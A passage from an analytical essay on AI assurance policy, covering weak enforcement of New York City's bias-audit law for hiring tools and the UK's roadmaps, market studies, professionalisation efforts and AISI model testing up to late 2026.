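New York City took a stricter approach with Local Law 144. The city enacted it on 11 December 2021, three days after the roadmap appeared, according to *NYC Local Law 144*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit uses the same kind of ratio as the invented CV case, comparing each sex and racial group with the most selected one. The law sets no minimum for this ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a biased tool.

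The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), based on interviews with auditors and other experts, concluded that the law had failed to create a robust system of independent auditing. By March 2024 there were only about 20 published audits in a city of some 200,000 employers. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, so an employer could argue that a person always made the final choice. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) warned lawmakers about giving companies this much discretion. That discretion also makes the number of audits hard to interpret, because an employer without an audit may have no tool that the law covers.

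Auditors told the Ada Lovelace Institute that some employers commissioned audits and then kept them private. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of possible discrimination, so a published audit could help someone sue. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reasoned that lawyers might consider breaking the city's law less risky than publishing such evidence.

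The audits that did appear were often weak. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports published by November 2024. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.80, so employers did not hide every unfavourable result. But 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and some auditors had used randomly generated scores in place of real ones. One auditor gave tools a "pass", and the researchers found no published case of it failing one.

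Missing data can greatly change a result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.80, and the employer did not record the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the ratio would be 0.53. If they were all women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They acknowledged that the missing applicants were unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

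Auditors also disagreed about their role. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that some firms prepared employers for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on improving the results and some certified other auditors' work. It recommended keeping these roles separate and listing accredited auditors on a public register, as accountants do. This supports the CDEI's view that auditors need professional standards. The law also had some modest successes, giving auditors a common test and leading some companies to adopt wider safeguards.

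According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller reviewed the responsible city department's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect the department to enforce more aggressively in general.

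New York's experience is a bad sign for a voluntary market, although the city did not test one. Employers withheld audits that the law required them to publish, and without such a law they could withhold them freely. A voluntary market is more promising where the buyer suffers if the system fails. An employer has much less reason to pay for evidence that a CV tool treats rejected applicants unfairly. For harms of that kind, the CDEI's balance of roles probably needs a regulator that can demand the evidence and act on it.

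### Harms before a system is finished

AI also harms some people who are even further from the buyer than a job applicant. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) objected in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* that assurance concentrates on harms from AI systems in use and neglects those during development. Computer hardware requires minerals such as cobalt, most of which comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where an estimated 40,000 children work in the mines. Developers also use low-paid workers to label data, consume large amounts of energy to train models, and may take personal data or creative work without permission. An auditor could find a finished system accurate and fair without examining any of these harms.

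Laptops and search engines may cause many of the same harms, but Thomas and colleagues thought that AI made some of them worse and added new ones. They wanted AI assurance to build on general supply-chain checks rather than rely on those checks alone. They proposed impact assessments that cover the whole supply chain and independent certification, at a price that small firms can afford. They also wanted public monitoring where industry's own checks are not enough.

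The objection identifies a gap in the roadmap. The CDEI described affected individuals as citizens, consumers and employees who encounter AI or are subject to its decisions, which leaves out miners and data labellers abroad. A buyer who only wants to know whether a product works is unlikely to pay for a check on these workers' behalf.

Early checks could help the eventual users as well. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) recommends outside evaluation while an organisation is still deciding whether to build a system, when problems are easier to fix. The evaluator has to judge the plan at that stage because there is no system to test yet.

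## What was done between 2022 and late 2026

For three years after the roadmap, the UK government mostly published guidance, set up new institutions and measured the market. In 2025 it wrote a second roadmap with the steps in a different order, and most of the practical work on that plan began in 2026. Unlike New York, the UK did not make AI audits compulsory.

### Guidance and new institutions, 2022 to 2024

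The AI Standards Hub, which the National AI Strategy had promised, opened in 2022 to help shape global AI standards. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, was one of its founding partners.

That same year, the CDEI asked companies what encouraged them to use assurance and what discouraged them. *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) describes its roundtables, interviews and survey, which covered recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. The CDEI chose these sectors because their main risks differ: discrimination in recruitment, fraud and cyberattack in finance, and danger to life on the roads. Companies particularly wanted someone to point them to suitable guidance. The CDEI responded with a portfolio of case studies submitted by companies themselves. These can show buyers what assurance looks like in practice, but companies have little reason to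 submit their failures.

In 2021 the government had not yet decided how to regulate AI. Its White Paper of March 2023 kept existing regulators in charge and gave them shared principles without legal force, so each regulator would decide for itself whether to ask for assurance. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *AI follow up report* found the government's approach still in line with the Committee's 2020 advice to work through existing regulators.

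In November 2023, the government set up its own testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests the most advanced "frontier" models, often before their developers release them. A few months later, the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a directorate within DSIT.

The accreditation forum that the CDEI had proposed, with the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) among its members, left little record. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) discusses accreditation at length without mentioning the forum, so the forum probably either never met or achieved little.

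### How big is the market?

In November 2024 DSIT published *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a market study based on an industry survey, interviews and focus groups. The consultancy Frontier Economics wrote the economic assessment. The study reports that in 2024, 524 companies supplying AI assurance had about 12,500 assurance jobs and £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what companies produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it. That averages about 24 jobs and £1.9 million of gross value added per company.

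DSIT counts 524 companies "operating in the market" but only 161 UK-based assurance firms. The other 363 must therefore be based abroad or mainly do something else. DSIT also calls third-party firms a relatively small part of the market, since companies that develop or use AI can do assurance too. The £1.01 billion figure is therefore a poor measure of how much independent checking takes place.

DSIT forecasts that the AI assurance market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed, which would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. In a statement that BCS published in June 2026, Sue Daley of techUK said the market could grow six-fold over a decade. That is about 20% a year and would produce a market of some £6 billion, a third of DSIT's figure. DSIT's forecast depends on how widely businesses adopt AI, which the assurance industry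 can only partly influence.

The CDEI had hoped AI assurance would become an industry worth billions, like cyber security. A market of £1 billion is a respectable start, but there is no comparable figure for 2021, so it is impossible to say how much of the growth came after the roadmap or whether the roadmap caused any of it.

### DSIT's second roadmap

In September 2025 DSIT named four barriers to a good third-party market:

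- Quality: buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad. People can earn certificates in AI assurance, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. DSIT also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- Skills: an assurer may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and technical standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and often impractical.
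- Information access: companies may refuse to show an auditor their training data or models for fear of losing trade secrets. Others don't know what the auditor needs and worry about disclosing too much.
- Innovation: new AI systems need new tests, but outside firms see little of how developers build those systems, and investors have weak incentives to fund the research.

DSIT set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, to pay for ways to check "high-capability" AI. This was a considerable change of subject from the start of the CDEI's programme, which dealt with biased decisions in fields like recruitment and policing.

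DSIT compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance. In the case of the invented CV tool, the auditor could qualify as a member of a profession, her method of testing for bias could be certified, or her firm could be accredited. DSIT's plan did not cover a quality mark for the CV tool itself.

In 2021 the CDEI had wanted to start by accrediting specific services, but DSIT put the profession first. It thought the market too immature to get the full benefit of the other two routes, for these reasons:

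- Certifying a process can be slow and expensive, especially for small firms. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average.
- Assurers often combine several methods to suit the client, so a certificate for one method covers only part of the job.
- Experts still disagree about best practice. A certificate could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and could make it harder for a firm to improve its method later.
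- Assurance firms do such varied work that it would be hard to write general requirements for accrediting them, and few standards exist to accredit them against.

Some of these objections also apply to creating a profession, since an exam in AI auditing requires agreement on what a good audit is. DSIT partly accepted this. It thought a regulated professional body would be premature and asked for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework first. Certification could come later, perhaps starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. One advantage of starting with people is that a code can require honesty and independence before anyone has agreed on how to measure bias. But even a well-qualified auditor of the CV tool would still need a standard to judge it by.

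The CDEI's first step had begun. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard it had been waiting for, came out in December 2023, and by September 2025 UKAS was piloting accreditation for the bodies that certify companies against it. DSIT mentioned the pilot but considered such efforts limited in scope. Accreditation of this kind shows a buyer that a certifier can judge how a company manages AI, but not that an auditor can test a CV tool.

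### What practitioners thought of a profession

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), published two months before DSIT's plan, examined the case for an AI assurance profession. It drew on interviews with 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance should test what organisations claim about the performance and risks of their AI. They also agreed that assurers need technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk, but they did not agree on how much of each is needed or how to apply it.

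Some interviewees wanted standards for consistency, while others found that they narrowed what assurers looked at. Interviewees supported certifying professionals but disagreed about who should certify them, and warned that certificates might not make the work much better. Their warning is somewhat more credible because people already working in a field usually gain from a qualification that keeps others out. The 15 interviews show what the disagreements are, but are too few to show how common each view is.

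Groves and colleagues recommended modular certification so that assurers could specialise in sectors such as finance or social media. They thought regulation and market forces were likely to drive professionalisation, at a time when governments were deregulating and a proposed UK AI bill was in doubt. They thought that without pressure from regulators, assurers would have to show clients how assurance could help them win customers and increase revenue.

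Their definition of "third-party" is also stricter than DSIT's. They use the term only for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, though they admit that the line is not always clear in practice. An auditor hired by the CV tool's developer is therefore a second party, however separate the two firms are. Much of the "third-party" market that DSIT wants to build consists of firms that sell services to the companies they assess, as the credit rating agencies did.

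### The consortium, the measurement centre and the fund

DSIT had promised a consortium to develop the profession. It launched one on 9 June 2026, the date of Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS leads it, with Emma McGuigan as chair. The other founding members are:

- UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI), NPL and the Chartered Quality Institute
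- the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose researcher Lara Groves was the lead author of *Going pro?*
- two independent experts, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith

techUK runs an industry advisory group, and there are also observers. The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS lists what it should produce in that time: the skills framework, the code of ethics with a process for registering practitioners, and a statement of what information assurers need. It should also make recommendations on data standards, on fitting in with EU and US rules, and on how the profession might grow.

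Several members have a stake in the outcome. BCS had already called for registration of assurance professionals, BSI sells an algorithm auditing service, and UKAS would accredit any certifiers. These organisations also have the relevant expertise, so some self-interest is hard to avoid. None of the founding members is a regulator or represents the people AI is used to assess, such as job applicants, which is a more serious gap.

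Neither the code nor the skills framework had appeared by late September 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event on 28 September, described work on both as "underway" and reported that the sector still had no agreed competency framework or professional body. The consortium's first year ends in June 2027, six months after the end of the five-year period that the CDEI had set for achieving a thriving ecosystem.

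On 29 January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL, to deliver the innovation fund's objectives. According to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a procurement record, the centre is to research how to evaluate AI, speed up the development of new testing tools, help companies validate their assurance products, and share knowledge across the sector.

Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, put the government's investment in the centre at £10.5 million. If all of that came from the £11 million fund, only about £500,000 would be left for others. DSIT had planned to open the fund for applications in spring 2026. The OECD's database entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), listed the fund as active in July, but in September techUK still described applications as upcoming.

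The centre was also at an early stage. In *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, Crick (2026) explained that NPL had opened a call for evidence, running from September to 9 October, to help decide which testing problems to tackle first. Crick pointed out that a buyer may learn little from a test on one dataset about how the system will perform with other data and different human oversight, which is a problem a measurement institute is well placed to study.

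### A change of government

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT. Kanishka Narayan, who had launched the consortium as AI minister, kept the AI brief and became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office and divided DSIT's other work among several departments, without specifying which of them would take on assurance policy.

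The new government seems to have kept the policy. The consortium was still working in September, and NPL issued its call for evidence after the reorganisation. An abrupt change of course looks unlikely because the same minister is in a more senior post. But ministers had not publicly recommitted to the 2025 roadmap, and the consortium's term will end under a government that did not set it up.

### The six priorities again

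The best evidence on demand, the first of the CDEI's 2021 priorities, comes from techUK, which is an interested party because many of its members sell technology. It reports that investors want assurance evidence before they commit money, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that buyers increasingly write AI governance into contracts, but it gives no figures. Progress has been poor on another of the CDEI's aims, making clear who is accountable for which risks. BCS notes that no single rule determines who within an organisation is responsible for AI assurance. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, an issue developers and buyers were already arguing about in 2021.

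The supply side of the market looks healthier. DSIT found signs of growth at 80% of the UK's specialised assurance firms, and found that the UK market is larger relative to economic activity than those in the US, Germany and France. It also found that the quality of what these firms sell is unclear, so its study cannot show whether buyers are getting reliable evidence for their money.

Standards have advanced roughly in the order the CDEI wanted. Besides ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, there are now standards for performance testing, bias audits and risk assessment. BSI's auditing service uses ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias. DSIT considered many of these standards too new to be widely used. Measurement remains the weaker area because there are no common benchmarks, so buyers can hardly compare different providers' results.

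Professionalisation has seen the most activity but has produced the fewest results so far. The UKAS pilot is the most concrete step, but it concerns certifiers of management systems. The code and skills framework are still to come.

Regulators have monitored AI but have not turned many of their concerns into requirements that auditors can check. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of its kind, run with the Financial Conduct Authority. It helps regulators see how firms use AI, but it sets no standard for auditors to check firms against. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal position across the economy "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them.

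The main advance on the last priority, independent research, is AISI. The government now has technical staff who can test frontier models before release, which it could not do in 2021. AISI has also piloted secure environments with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which outsiders can evaluate a model without taking confidential information out. But AISI is a state body, whereas the CDEI meant research by academics, journalists and campaigners. The consortium is still working out what access commercial assurers need.

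### The limits of goodwill

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that even AISI depends on the consent of the companies it tests. It has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. A private assurance firm has much less influence than a government institute, so it can expect to be refused more easily.

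To fix this, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted AISI to do more for the domestic assurance industry. They did not propose a law. AISI's free evaluation software, Inspect, could become a common standard and lower costs for new firms. AISI could also help set the requirements for checking AI in critical national infrastructure, and UKAS could then recognise firms that meet them. This would give public bodies a list of suppliers and could help the firms win private clients. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, which is currently security research.

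This plan addresses a weakness in both roadmaps, since a government that buys assurance creates demand for it instead of only hoping that demand will appear. It would work best for systems the state buys or depends on, because a private employer could still choose not to have its CV tool checked.

Two parliamentary committees wanted legislation. In September 2026 one of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties for organisations that damage human rights. These proposals went well beyond the government's approach, which the committee described as focused on growth, with important steps on national security.

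In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reached a similar view of frontier AI. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, reports of incidents, or any action when a company and a public body disagree about safety. It listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps it wanted the government to close. The committee also thought the UK could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, so it evidently did not see regulation as a threat to the industry.

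The government had two months to answer the human rights committee. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by the deadline, and campaigners wrote to the Prime Minister to protest.
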